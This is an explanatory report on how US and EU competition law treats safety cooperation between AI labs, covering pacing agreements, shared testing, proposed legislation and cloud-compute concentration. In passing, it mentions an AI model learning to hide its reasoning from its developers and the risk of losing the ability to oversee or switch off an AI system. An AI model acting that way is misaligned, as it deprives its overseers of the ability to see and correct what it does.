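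A lab can describe a planned project to the Justice Department and request a business review letter. The department may say that it does not currently intend to sue, say that it cannot promise not to, or decline to answer. In 2020, it told Avanci, which licenses many companies' 5G patents as a package, that its plan was unlikely to harm competition. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter carries weight, but it does not stop private lawsuits. The process also often takes months, which is too slow for a researcher who needs to warn other labs about a dangerous jailbreak within days.

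The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers a broad range of joint testing, experiments and exchanges of research information. Felstead thinks that common methods for attacking models and shared benchmarks would probably qualify. Partners can limit the damages they might owe by notifying the government within 90 days of signing an agreement. A defendant who wins may also recover legal fees if the claim was frivolous. But the act guarantees the rule of reason only to people who make or perform a contract, so it does not suit informal calls between researchers. The act also excludes exchanges of price, sales and marketing information that the project does not need.

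Congress extended this act to standard-setting bodies in 2004. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part in it, and the organisation must be open, balance the interests involved and provide a right of appeal. A group of the six largest labs would struggle to meet those conditions. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, suggests a related approach in which a professional association of AI engineers, comparable to a medical or bar association, forbids its members to build unsafe AI. The paper argues only that a court might consider the rule under the rule of reason, and only if the rule did not directly affect price or output. It would be hard to ban the building of certain models without such an effect.

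The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives the strongest protection, because it blocks private claims as well as federal ones, but it covers only cyber threats. A lab could probably use it to warn others that its model was writing malware for a criminal group, but probably not that its model had learned to hide its reasoning from its developers. Congress also wrote the act to expire. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, and a government funding law revived it six weeks later for a limited period, so labs that rely on it need to check its current expiry date before they share anything.

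### Felstead's proposals and the bill in Congress

Felstead proposes changes to most of these routes. The agencies could restore the guidelines with an express safe harbour for AI safety research, or issue a short statement like the one on cybersecurity. Congress could copy the 2015 act's shield and also amend the cooperative research act to permit restrictions on output that are demonstrably tied to a specific danger, limited in time and open to review. The amendment is the boldest proposal because it would give some pauses rule-of-reason treatment, which the present act denies them.

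Felstead drew on a bill that the Law Reform Institute was drafting in 2025. The institute also advised on a later proposal, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which was introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 with Democratic and Republican sponsors in both chambers. The Act lists six kinds of risk, including help with biological weapons, distillation by China or three other named countries, and loss of the ability to oversee or switch off an AI system. It would let labs share information about these risks, help each other and coordinate delays in developing or releasing models.

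Under the bill, the labs would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce a listed risk. They would have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay, and the department could ask a court to stop conduct likely to increase the danger. These safeguards are stricter than those in the 2015 act, but it would still be up to the labs to propose a delay, and a government with doubts would have to go to court.

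### Does uncertainty deter cooperation?

Labs and their advisers have long said that antitrust uncertainty discourages cooperation on safety. Anthropic told a federal agency that regulators should issue guidance on safety coordination, and Just Security reports that employees of leading labs often privately blame company lawyers for the lack of cooperation. A 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI predicted that, without guidance or a safe harbour, cautious legal teams would not allow significant cooperation between ordinary employees. A similar problem arose in cybersecurity, where the agencies found in 2014 that some companies had followed their lawyers' advice not to share threat information. However, most of these sources would benefit from looser rules, and the Just Security article recommends a bill that its writers had helped to develop.

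Labs have cooperated anyway. The Forum's information-sharing agreement came three months after the agencies withdrew the guidelines, and the cross-evaluation followed five months later. In 2026 Anthropic gave Apple, Google, Microsoft and others early access to its Mythos model so they could find and fix security flaws, though some antitrust lawyers thought this risked violating section 1. Andreessen Horowitz also notes that the largest technology companies kept collaborating despite the uncertainty. Even Just Security concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation.

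The timing of Anthropic's request also weakens the case against withdrawing the 2000 guidelines. The company asked for guidance while they were still in force, so they had not given it the certainty it wanted, and restoring them unchanged probably would not either.

Distillation is the best test of whether antitrust law deters cooperation, because every member of the Forum loses money when a competitor copies its model and so has a commercial reason to work with the others to prevent it. Fear of antitrust law therefore explains their failure to discuss countermeasures better than commercial secrecy does, even allowing for Meserole's interest in saying so. The evidence is much weaker for unreleased models, since a lab would hesitate to give one to a rival even without antitrust law. Legal uncertainty seems to have narrowed cooperation between labs more than it has prevented it.

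### Five kinds of cooperation, from least to most risky

| Cooperation | Main danger under US law | Best protection now |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing each other's public models | Very little, since customers can run similar tests | None needed |
| 2. Warning each other about jailbreaks, misuse and accidents | Commercial information may slip in | The 2014 statement; the 2015 act for cyber threats, while in force |
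| 3. Writing common tests and safety standards | Standards that shut out smaller developers | Cooperative research act; an open standards body |
| 4. Testing each other's unreleased models | Rivals learn release dates and capabilities | A notified research contract; a business review letter |
| 5. Agreeing to delay or pause models | A court may see a restriction of output and condemn it per se | A new statute, or possibly a section 708 agreement |

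Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to the first four, and Felstead expects most of this work to survive it. The ranking depends on each project's details. A common test becomes much riskier if the labs promise to withhold any model that fails it, because the test then works as a pause. Labs can warn each other by sharing a list of suspicious accounts, but agreeing to refuse those customers could look like a boycott. Labs can reduce the risk in the fourth kind by letting an outside body run the tests and report only safety results, so that no competitor sees the model.

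Good intentions do not lower a project's antitrust risk. Suppose several labs agreed to give the government three months to examine each new model before release, because none wanted to wait alone. The public might benefit, but the labs would still have agreed to delay their releases, and under the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* they could not count on public safety as a defence.

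### The consultation and the three schools

The consultation fits the Chicago school best. Its organisers and most of the commenters described here assume that joint research usually helps consumers and that unclear rules stop useful projects, though they would still condemn agreements on output. Neo-Brandeisian ideas may help to explain why Khan's FTC distrusted safe harbours in 2024, but the withdrawal fits them awkwardly, because the 20 per cent zone mainly protected the small firms whose cooperation Brandeis had defended. An ordoliberal would welcome published general rules and insist that they keep standards open to newcomers. Party politics explains much of the sequence equally well, since Democratic appointees withdrew the guidelines just before leaving office and a Republican who had dissented reopened the subject. National security is another likely motive, since in April the White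 House promised to help companies coordinate against Chinese distillation. The schools differ most on cooperation between the largest labs, and how the agencies will treat it remains unknown until they publish new guidelines.

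## Safety agreements under Article 101 of the EU Treaty

A lab could satisfy every American enforcer and still break European law. Article 101 applies to any company whose agreements affect competition in the EU, wherever it is based, and all the leading labs have customers there. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Customers can also sue for damages, which may exceed the fine.

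The most detailed study of how Article 101 applies to AI safety cooperation is Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021), in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology. They examined fourteen forms of cooperation, from lending staff and reporting accidents to promises that would take effect only once AI had become far more powerful. They concluded that careful drafting could keep such cooperation from raising serious competition concerns.

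### How little it takes to make an agreement

Article 101 covers formal agreements, decisions of trade associations and "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Hua and Belfield explain that an agreement counts even if it is partial, conditional or never carried out. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile operators, the Court of Justice held that a single meeting could be enough for a concerted practice. Authorities may presume that companies that stay in the market act on what they learned from their rivals.

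By this standard, the private working group alleged in the *Buist* lawsuit would matter more than the executives' public posts. If the labs discussed how fast to develop their next models, a European authority could presume that each took the others' plans into account. Public statements carry some risk too. In 2016 fourteen container shipping lines promised the Commission to change how they announced price rises, after it objected that they might be using the announcements to signal their intentions to one another. Anthropic's June 2026 statement that it would expect to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same is therefore riskier than its November delay, which had no such condition.

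### By object or by effect

Some agreements, called restrictions "by object", are so harmful by nature that the Commission does not have to prove their effects. Among these, Hua and Belfield list price fixing, limits on output, payments to a rival to delay a competing product, and exchanges of information that reduce uncertainty about what competitors will do. For any other agreement, the Commission has to show a restriction "by effect", which usually means defining the market and comparing competition in it with what would have happened without the agreement.

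A pacing agreement between AI labs is probably a restriction by object. The closest precedent is from July 2021, when the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The three carmakers could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete by doing so. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. Labs would reply that their case is different because a pause would hold back a more dangerous product rather than a cleaner one.

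That reply would probably come too early in the analysis. In 2008 the Court considered a plan by Irish beef processors to cut the industry's capacity by a quarter, with the companies that stayed paying those that left. The plan was meant to rescue an industry in crisis, and a government task force had recommended it. The Court still classified it as a restriction by object and left the parties to argue about its benefits under Article 101(3).

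Shared safety testing is much less likely to fall into this category. When the Commission fined the carmakers, it also told them which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including quality standards for the exhaust-cleaning fluid and joint work on dosing software. Shared tests for dangerous capabilities resemble that work. But a tester who sees another lab's unreleased model may also learn its launch date and main selling points, and exchanging those could itself be a restriction by object.

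### The four conditions applied

In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition endangered the public. Article 101(3) allows that argument, according to Hua and Belfield, who accept improvements in safety as a benefit that can outweigh higher prices or lower output. But under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), the companies have to prove that their agreement meets all four conditions of Article 101(3).

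| Condition | Pacing agreement | Shared safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical or economic progress | Labs must show that the extra time would produce safer models, and how much safer | Testers find faults that the developer missed |
| Fair share for consumers | Customers wait longer for better models, so the added safety must be worth at least as much to them | Customers get safer models and lose little |
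| Only indispensable restrictions | Labs must explain why outside evaluators, common tests or separate delays would not be enough | Labs must keep prices, release dates and other plans out of the exchange |
| Competition survives | Doubtful if every leading lab joins, unless they still compete hard on something else | Labs continue to compete on new models |

The fair-share condition is the hardest for a pacing agreement to meet, because the Commission looks mainly at the customers in the affected market. Amodei warned of a botnet that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Suppose, using invented figures, that such a disaster would cost Europe €200 billion, that a joint delay would make it one percentage point less likely, and that the delay would cost the labs' European customers €1 billion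 in lost quality.

| Whose benefit counts | Expected benefit | Cost to customers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in Europe | 1% × €200 billion = €2 billion | €1 billion | Passes |
| Only the labs' customers, who would bear a tenth of the damage | €200 million | €1 billion | Fails |

In the second case, the delay would have to make the disaster five percentage points less likely to break even. No one can currently measure such a change with confidence, and because the labs bear the burden of proof, honest disagreement about the figure would count against them.

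A 1999 decision is more encouraging. The Commission approved an agreement in which most of Europe's washing-machine makers stopped producing and importing their least efficient models. It estimated the benefits to society at more than seven times the extra cost of buying more efficient machines, but it also found that buyers would recover that cost through lower electricity bills. Rivals can therefore lawfully agree to withdraw products. The labs would have to identify a similar benefit that their own customers receive and the Commission can calculate.

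Anthropic's November delay weakens the case that a pact is indispensable, because it showed that one lab can wait at least six weeks without an agreement. The labs would have a stronger case if they argued for a longer delay than any of them could sustain alone.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, the company will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hua and Belfield call the promise the Assist Clause and present it as a way to keep companies from neglecting safety in a race to be first. They acknowledge that it could require a company to effectively shut down, but think that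 extreme risks can justify the sacrifice.

Article 101 requires at least two parties, and OpenAI's charter is a unilateral promise until a rival accepts it. The charter said OpenAI would work out the details in separate agreements, and Hua and Belfield considered whether the authorities might treat the promise and its later execution as a single, continuous infringement. If several labs signed a version of the charter, it would be an agreement from the first day, even if they never had occasion to act on it.

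The clause's two promises, to assist a rival and to stop competing with it, carry very different risks. Assisting a rival with safety research resembles ordinary joint research, and Article 101(3) is most favourable to partners with complementary skills. A promise to stop competing looks like a market exit agreed with the company that benefits from it, which is close to paying a competitor to stay away. OpenAI could reduce the risk by helping the leading project with safety while deciding for itself whether to continue its own work, but this would remove much of the clause's value, since its purpose was to end the race.

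OpenAI could also merge with the leading project, a form of cooperation that Hua and Belfield discuss. European law gives merging companies the certainty they otherwise lack, because the Commission must approve or prohibit a notified merger before it takes effect. Two labs that only wanted to stop racing would have to rely on their lawyers' advice instead. This fits Paul's argument that antitrust favours coordination through ownership over coordination among independent companies.

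Hua and Belfield also mention *Wouters* (2002), a case about Dutch lawyers in which the Court held that a professional rule could fall outside Article 101 altogether if it was reasonably necessary for the proper practice of the profession. They note that the rule had a public-law character, which the Assist Clause lacks. In December 2023 the Court limited this reasoning further, ruling in cases about football and skating that it does not apply to restrictions by object.

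### What the 2023 guidelines added

In 2023, two years after the Yale article, the Commission replaced its guidance on cooperation between competitors. Three parts of the new package are relevant to AI safety, though the guidelines do not deal with it specifically.

The regulation on joint research automatically exempts agreements between competitors whose combined market share is at most 25 per cent, if they meet its other conditions. The leading labs together would probably exceed that share in any market for AI models. Even below the threshold, the exemption would not cover an agreement merely to pause, because it would involve no joint research.

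Under the guidelines' chapter on standards, an agreement on a standard normally falls outside Article 101 if anyone in the market can help set the standard, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone has access to the standard on fair terms. A common method for testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon could meet these conditions, but a pacing agreement could not, because it would achieve little unless compliance were compulsory. Some safety agreements would fall between the two, such as a promise by each lab to pass a certain test before releasing a model.

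The guidelines also contain a new chapter on sustainability agreements, meaning agreements between competitors that serve environmental or social goals. It has its own "soft safe harbour" for voluntary standards, which requires either that the standard does not significantly raise prices or lower quality, or that the participants hold no more than 20 per cent of the market. A joint slowdown of the leading labs would fail both tests. The chapter's general reasoning would help them more:

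- A company that acts alone may suffer a "first-mover disadvantage", and this can make an agreement indispensable. This is the labs' own argument about why they cannot slow down alone.
- Benefits to society count if the people who receive them largely overlap with the customers who pay. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel, for example, also breathe cleaner air.
- An agreement may cover a whole industry if the companies still compete on at least one important aspect, and a temporary loss of competition is acceptable if it has no lasting effect.

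People use AI in most kinds of work, so the overlap between customers and beneficiaries could be large, and the second row of the example above may be too pessimistic. British guidance on green agreements is even more generous for climate benefits. But the EU chapter makes an agreement harder to justify where the law already requires each company to achieve the goal. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the largest models to test them and reduce systemic risks, so labs would have to show that their agreement went further.

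These arguments rely on analogy, since the chapter's examples don't include safety from a runaway AI system. A competition official might reasonably doubt that a guideline written for packaging and fuel should govern how fast a new technology develops.

### Whether Europe has anyone to ask

Before May 2004, companies notified an agreement to the Commission, which alone could exempt it under Article 101. Since then, companies have assessed their own agreements, and national authorities and courts can apply all of Article 101. Constantin noted the end of individual exemptions on the day Amodei requested an American waiver. He added that the only soft safe harbour Brussels had since written for competitors' standards covered sustainability. However, the general chapter on standards offers much the same protection without calling it a safe harbour.

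The Commission also kept the power, under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, to find that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement when the "Community public interest" requires it. Such a decision binds national authorities and courts, so customers could not win a case against the agreement by persuading a national judge to disagree with the Commission. An American business review letter does not bind courts in private lawsuits.

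Companies cannot apply for this decision, however, because the Commission acts on its own initiative. The Commission must still apply existing law, finding either that the agreement does not restrict competition or that it meets the four conditions. An agreement that failed the fair-share test would remain illegal even if the Commission supported it. This makes Article 10 much weaker than a waiver, which would permit an agreement that competition law forbids.

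The Commission does not appear ever to have used its Article 10 power. A staff paper by the European Commission (2009) reported no Article 10 decisions in the first five years. It explained that officials did not want to recreate the old exemptions in the interest of individual companies, and that regular discussions among Europe's competition authorities had kept them consistent without formal decisions. By comparison, the Commission took 225 enforcement decisions between May 2004 and August 2024, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). A safety agreement between labs would be a better candidate than most for an Article 10 decision, because it raises a new legal question across all 27 member states, and one purpose of these decisions is to show national authorities how to approach such questions.

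Labs can ask the Commission's staff for an informal guidance letter, which a notice of October 2022 allows on new or unresolved questions. The Commission issued two in July 2025, one on port operators' plans to buy electric equipment together and one on carmakers' joint negotiation of patent licences. It can also act quickly. In April 2020, within weeks of the first lockdowns, it sent a letter of comfort to an association of medicine makers that wanted to coordinate supplies for hospitals. These letters do not bind courts, and the 2020 letter may be a weak precedent for safety agreements because the medicine makers wanted to raise output. Still, a lab that wants reassurance about testing a rival's unreleased model can ask the Commission for guidance.

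Europe has waived Article 101, but only for farmers. In spring 2020 the Commission used a provision of agricultural law to let producers of milk, potatoes and flowers plan their output together for six months. The Treaty lets lawmakers decide how far competition rules apply to agriculture, but it has no similar clause for technology. The European Parliament and member governments therefore could not simply suspend Article 101 for AI, the way Congress could suspend the Sherman Act. They could, however, order all labs to slow down. Companies that obey such a law would not infringe Article 101, because it covers only conduct they choose themselves.

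The EU therefore cannot grant a waiver, but labs could still seek a guidance letter on testing or try to interest the European Commission in an Article 10 decision. The Commission's *Newsroom* reports that the Commission is revising Regulation 1/2003, partly to keep up with the digital economy. Labs could use the revision to argue for a public-interest procedure that companies can start.

### Von der Leyen's invitation and Ribera's reply

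On 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei's essay, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen used her annual State of the Union speech to promise to invite the main labs to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", as quoted in The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). She noted that the heads of the most advanced companies had said it was time to slow down on AI that improves itself, and argued that if the people developing the technology thought so, Europe should too.

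This depends heavily on the judgment of a few executives, who did not all agree. The day before, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued that competition already gives labs an incentive to build safely (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). Von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting and named no companies, and as of early December the Commission does not appear to have announced a date or a guest list. She also promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries (Euronews, 2026, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*).

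If the meeting takes place, the labs should not treat the invitation as permission to coordinate. The Irish beef processors also had official encouragement for their plan, but that did not protect it from Article 101. The safest agenda would have each lab tell the Commission separately how fast it plans to move, and have the labs discuss only tests and safeguards with each other.

The day after von der Leyen's speech, her competition chief, Teresa Ribera, spoke at Fordham University in New York. Law360 reported her view that competition in AI reduces risk and her concern about the need to regulate AI companies. In the extract the European Commission published, she said that ordinary enforcement can come too late in fast-moving digital markets, which therefore need ex ante rules such as the Digital Markets Act. Since she took office, a key aim of her enforcement had been to stop large technology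 companies from using their past dominance to gain power in AI.

Competition between labs reduces some risks more than others. With more labs, no single company can dictate terms to governments or control what most people read, and customers who distrust one model can choose another. Hua and Belfield add that companies compete on responsible behaviour and lose customers when they fall short, as Facebook did after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over its users' data. But customers notice a privacy scandal more easily than a small probability of catastrophe, and most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers of the lab responsible. Competition therefore does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe and may increase it, because careful labs fall behind careless ones.

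Von der Leyen and Ribera need not contradict each other, since Ribera could support competition among labs that all have to follow the same safety law. In a Berlin speech in March, she said that enforcing competition law can support political goals, but that it is up to parliaments to choose those goals and decide what to give up for them. On that view, lawmakers should decide how fast AI develops, rather than labs through a private agreement.

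### Article 101 and the three schools

Ribera's position is the most ordoliberal of those described here. She wants general rules that keep markets open, leaves political trade-offs to parliaments and sees private economic power as a danger to public life. She has called competition policy a safeguard for democracy, according to MLex's *Competition policy should help protect democracy, EU's antitrust chief says* (2025), a view that a neo-Brandeisian would also endorse. Von der Leyen's offer to support the industry's own efforts is closer to the industry self-government that Eucken distrusted. The fair-share test would suit a Chicago economist because it focuses on what customers gain and lose. Even the self-assessment system has mixed origins, since in 1999 Germany's Monopolies Commission, an independent advisory body, opposed the switch to it. Industrial policy could explain Ribera's views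 equally well. In June 2026 she warned that Europe cannot remain secure if others control critical technologies (MLex, 2026), and most of the companies that her policy restrains are American.

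## US proposals to regulate or break up concentrated computing power

Some in the US share Ribera's concern that large technology companies will carry their dominance into AI, beginning with the chips and data centres that labs rent. The FTC has studied the contracts that make labs depend on cloud companies, and some legal scholars want to regulate those companies much as Congress once regulated railways. Opponents reply that labs like OpenAI and Anthropic could not have started without cloud companies to rent from.

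### How much compute a few companies own

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* lists Google as the largest owner, with around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. About three quarters of Google's share consists of chips it designed itself, while the other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia. Google's own chips therefore make up roughly 19 per cent of the world total, leaving Nvidia with at most about 80 per cent. Nvidia depends on its largest buyers, since four or five customers supplied about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI.

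These figures measure chip ownership. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, and OpenAI and Anthropic have depended almost entirely on the five big owners. Chip ownership is a reasonable guide to who controls the largest data centres, though the five companies rent some capacity from others.

Cloud services are less concentrated. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives estimates from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, for worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure:

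| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |
| SpaceX (including xAI) | Outside the top ten | 3% |
| Anthropic | Outside the top ten | 2% |

The three leaders' combined share has barely changed, from 61 per cent in 2023 to 63 per cent in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), and 61 per cent in 2026. Over those three years, quarterly spending grew from $68 billion to $168 billion. The figures cover all cloud infrastructure, including storage and ordinary business computing, so they are only a rough guide to the market where labs buy computing power.

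### The FTC's study of cloud partnerships

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order companies to answer questions about their business even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024, under Lina Khan, it sent such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies supplied information until September, and the staff combined it with public reports. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers three partnerships, with these publicly reported sums:

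| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the lab | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Lab's promised spending on the investor's cloud | "Billions" | At least $4 billion, before Amazon's second $4 billion investment | At least $3 billion |

The staff called the second row "circular spending". A cloud company invests in a lab, the lab spends much of the money on that company's computing, and the cloud company keeps its shares or its right to part of the profits. The investor also risks less than the headline sum. One cloud company wrote that it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if its partner failed.

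In return for their money, the cloud companies got rights that an ordinary supplier would not have. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. At least one contract effectively stopped a lab from releasing a model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to the lab's technology, and at least one of these companies planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. One cloud company received weekly revenue figures, and another called its partnership a "crystal ball" that showed what infrastructure AI would need.

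The labs benefited too. Some received discounts much larger than certain advertised ones, along with engineering help and access to the cloud companies' business customers. Microsoft built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI. The staff worried that such arrangements could leave less compute for other developers and make it hard for the labs to switch cloud providers. OpenAI, for example, still appeared to be moving its software to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the two companies announced their partnership.

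The FTC staff did not conclude that any term was illegal or had harmed competition. They did not define a market, and they said a proper assessment would need evidence from companies outside the study, such as rival cloud providers. They also removed or anonymised confidential details, so readers often cannot tell which company accepted which term.

The commission published the study on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office. Its two Republican members supported publication but objected to the section on possible consequences. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, advised readers to skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed, but thought the study described these partnerships in more detail than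 anything published before.

The study is strong evidence of what the contracts contained in 2024 but weak evidence of their effects. One of its main examples soon changed, as Microsoft gave up its exclusive position with OpenAI in January 2025 and its right of first refusal on new computing capacity that October. OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon the following month. This suggests that a lab with enough bargaining power can escape an exclusive contract, though it does not show that a smaller lab could.

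### Enforcement since the study

Ferguson, who was about to become the FTC's chairman, had argued in his statement that hasty regulation could "strangle this nascent technology in its cradle". But he also argued that AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, so the FTC had to prevent them from blunting that challenge by controlling AI developers.

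The Justice Department soon faced the same choice in its case against Google's search monopoly. It had asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, but dropped the request in March 2025, saying a ban on such investments could have unintended consequences for AI.

Large companies also found a way to gain a smaller rival's staff and technology without buying the company. American law requires companies to notify the agencies before large acquisitions of voting shares or assets. Hiring a startup's leaders and taking a non-exclusive licence to its technology normally counts as neither. A letter to both agencies, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), calls such deals "de facto mergers". Together with the FTC study, it describes six:

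| Deal | Date | What the larger company obtained | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | Access to models, most of the staff | About $650 million |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Licence, co-founders | Not given |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | Licence, co-founders | $2.7 billion |
| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | 49 per cent of the shares, chief executive | More than $14 billion |
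| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | Licence, chief executive, research team | $2.4 billion |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | Licence, founder, other staff | $20 billion |

The FTC opened inquiries into the first two deals and the Justice Department into the third. In January 2026 Ferguson announced that the FTC would review such hiring deals generally. An existing rule lets the agencies disregard a transaction's form if the parties chose it to avoid notification, but the agencies would have to prove that purpose. The rule also doesn't help them show that a deal harms competition.

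Meta's deal with Scale AI shows how much damage such an arrangement can do without a full takeover. Google, the largest customer of Scale's data-labelling business, planned to leave because it now saw Scale as part of Meta. Scale soon cut 200 jobs.

Enforcers have since turned to the chip industry. The FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs that chip makers depend on and has started to compete with them in data centres (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*). The Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face would tie developers who use Hugging Face to Nvidia's chips. By early December 2026, none of the inquiries into hiring deals or chips appeared to have led to a lawsuit.

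### The neo-Brandeisian programme

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) offer the fullest plan for going beyond such cases. They divide the industry into four layers (hardware, cloud computing, models and applications) and argue that a few companies control the lower ones. They say open models do not solve this problem because those models run on the same chips and clouds. Like Ribera, they prefer ex ante regulation, which they borrow from the law on railways, telephones and electricity.

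Advocates of a breakup mainly propose separating cloud computing from AI development. Congress did something similar in 1906, when it forbade railways to carry most goods they had a stake in, so that a railway could not favour its own coal over a rival's. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have to choose between selling compute and developing AI. A regulator can check whether a company is in a forbidden business much more easily than it can detect secret favouritism.

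Narechania and Sitaraman's second choice is to let companies stay in both businesses but require them to treat all customers equally. Cloud providers would publish their prices, accept every customer, and give their own AI teams no advantage. Chip designers and manufacturers could be under the same duty while chips remain scarce. Enforcement would be difficult because the regulator would depend on complaints from labs that are afraid of offending their suppliers.

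Equal treatment through a single published price would probably also raise costs for labs that have discounts now, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while a small developer might pay less. During a shortage, the regulator would have to decide who gets the chips. It could use a queue, which would favour whoever ordered first, or an auction, which would favour whoever had the most money.

The programme also includes a public option, meaning computing capacity that the government provides alongside private suppliers. The United States has a plan for one, the National AI Research Resource. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that it could become a contract to buy computing time from the same cloud companies. It is also small. In 2023 a federal task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, less than 2 per cent of what the world spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.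 A facility of that size would help university researchers far more than it would restrain Amazon's prices. Universities and nonprofits could also own a cloud cooperatively, as farmers own some of America's food companies.

Later writers outside this circle have extended the concern. Gail Slater, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Trump, has warned that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI through prices, bundling or access to compute. The economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey argue that market power in AI would do a "double harm" by lowering the wages of displaced workers and raising the price of the AI that replaces them.

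### The Chicago reply

Marar's *Artificial Intelligence and Antitrust Law* (2024), a Mercatus Center study, defends the consumer welfare standard against this programme. Few developers can afford their own data centres, so companies that rent out computing power make it easier for startups to enter the market. Models also go out of date quickly, and by February 2024 Google had already replaced the model behind its chatbot twice. On this view, enforcers should look for particular practices that exclude rivals, as they did in the case against Microsoft in 2001.

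Chicago economists would add that integration can be efficient, and the FTC study contains some evidence for this. One participant estimated that designing chips together with an AI developer had given cloud customers better performance for their money. Google is a larger example, since it designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models, and its chips are the strongest competition to Nvidia's. Narechania and Sitaraman partly accept this point, since they would let regulators keep chips and cloud together, but separate from models, if that worked better.

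Prices provide further support. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 found that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. However, better software can lower this cost while chips remain expensive. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of its products, exceeded 70 per cent in each of its financial years from 2024 to 2026.

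Marar warns that misguided enforcement could deter investment, and Ferguson warns that it could send AI development to hostile countries. But enforcers can also do harm by waiting. Bologa reports that advocates of intervention point to the early internet, where they believe a hands-off approach let companies monopolise important markets.

### What the figures support

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. Under the American merger guidelines of 2023, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The cloud shares for the third quarter of 2026 give the following results:

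| Market | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| All cloud providers | 26² + 19² + 16² + the smaller companies' squares | About 1,370 |
| Only Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with shares rescaled to 100% | 43² + 31² + 26² | About 3,500 |

A startup that needs a few hundred chips can choose among dozens of suppliers, as in the first row. A lab that needs a hundred thousand chips in one place has far fewer choices, which is closer to the second row. Chicago scholars and neo-Brandeisians can therefore both find support in the same data, depending on which customer they consider. The FTC staff, who had access to the contracts, did not say which market was the right one.

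New competitors are easier to see in cloud computing than in chip ownership. SpaceX, Anthropic and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, now have measurable shares of the cloud market, as Marar's argument would predict. But Synergy's chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge. The five largest owners' share of AI chips rose by eight percentage points in less than two years. Nvidia's high margins attracted new chip makers, including Groq, but Nvidia then paid $20 billion for Groq's technology and leaders. High profits can draw in competitors without creating lasting competition if the incumbent is free to absorb them.

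The newcomers also create a problem for separation. SpaceX sells compute and builds its own models. Synergy now counts Anthropic as a cloud provider, so a strict rule might apply to Anthropic too, depending on how the law defined cloud services. A rule meant to make labs independent of cloud companies could then stop labs from becoming cloud companies. Congress could avoid this by applying the rule only above a certain size.

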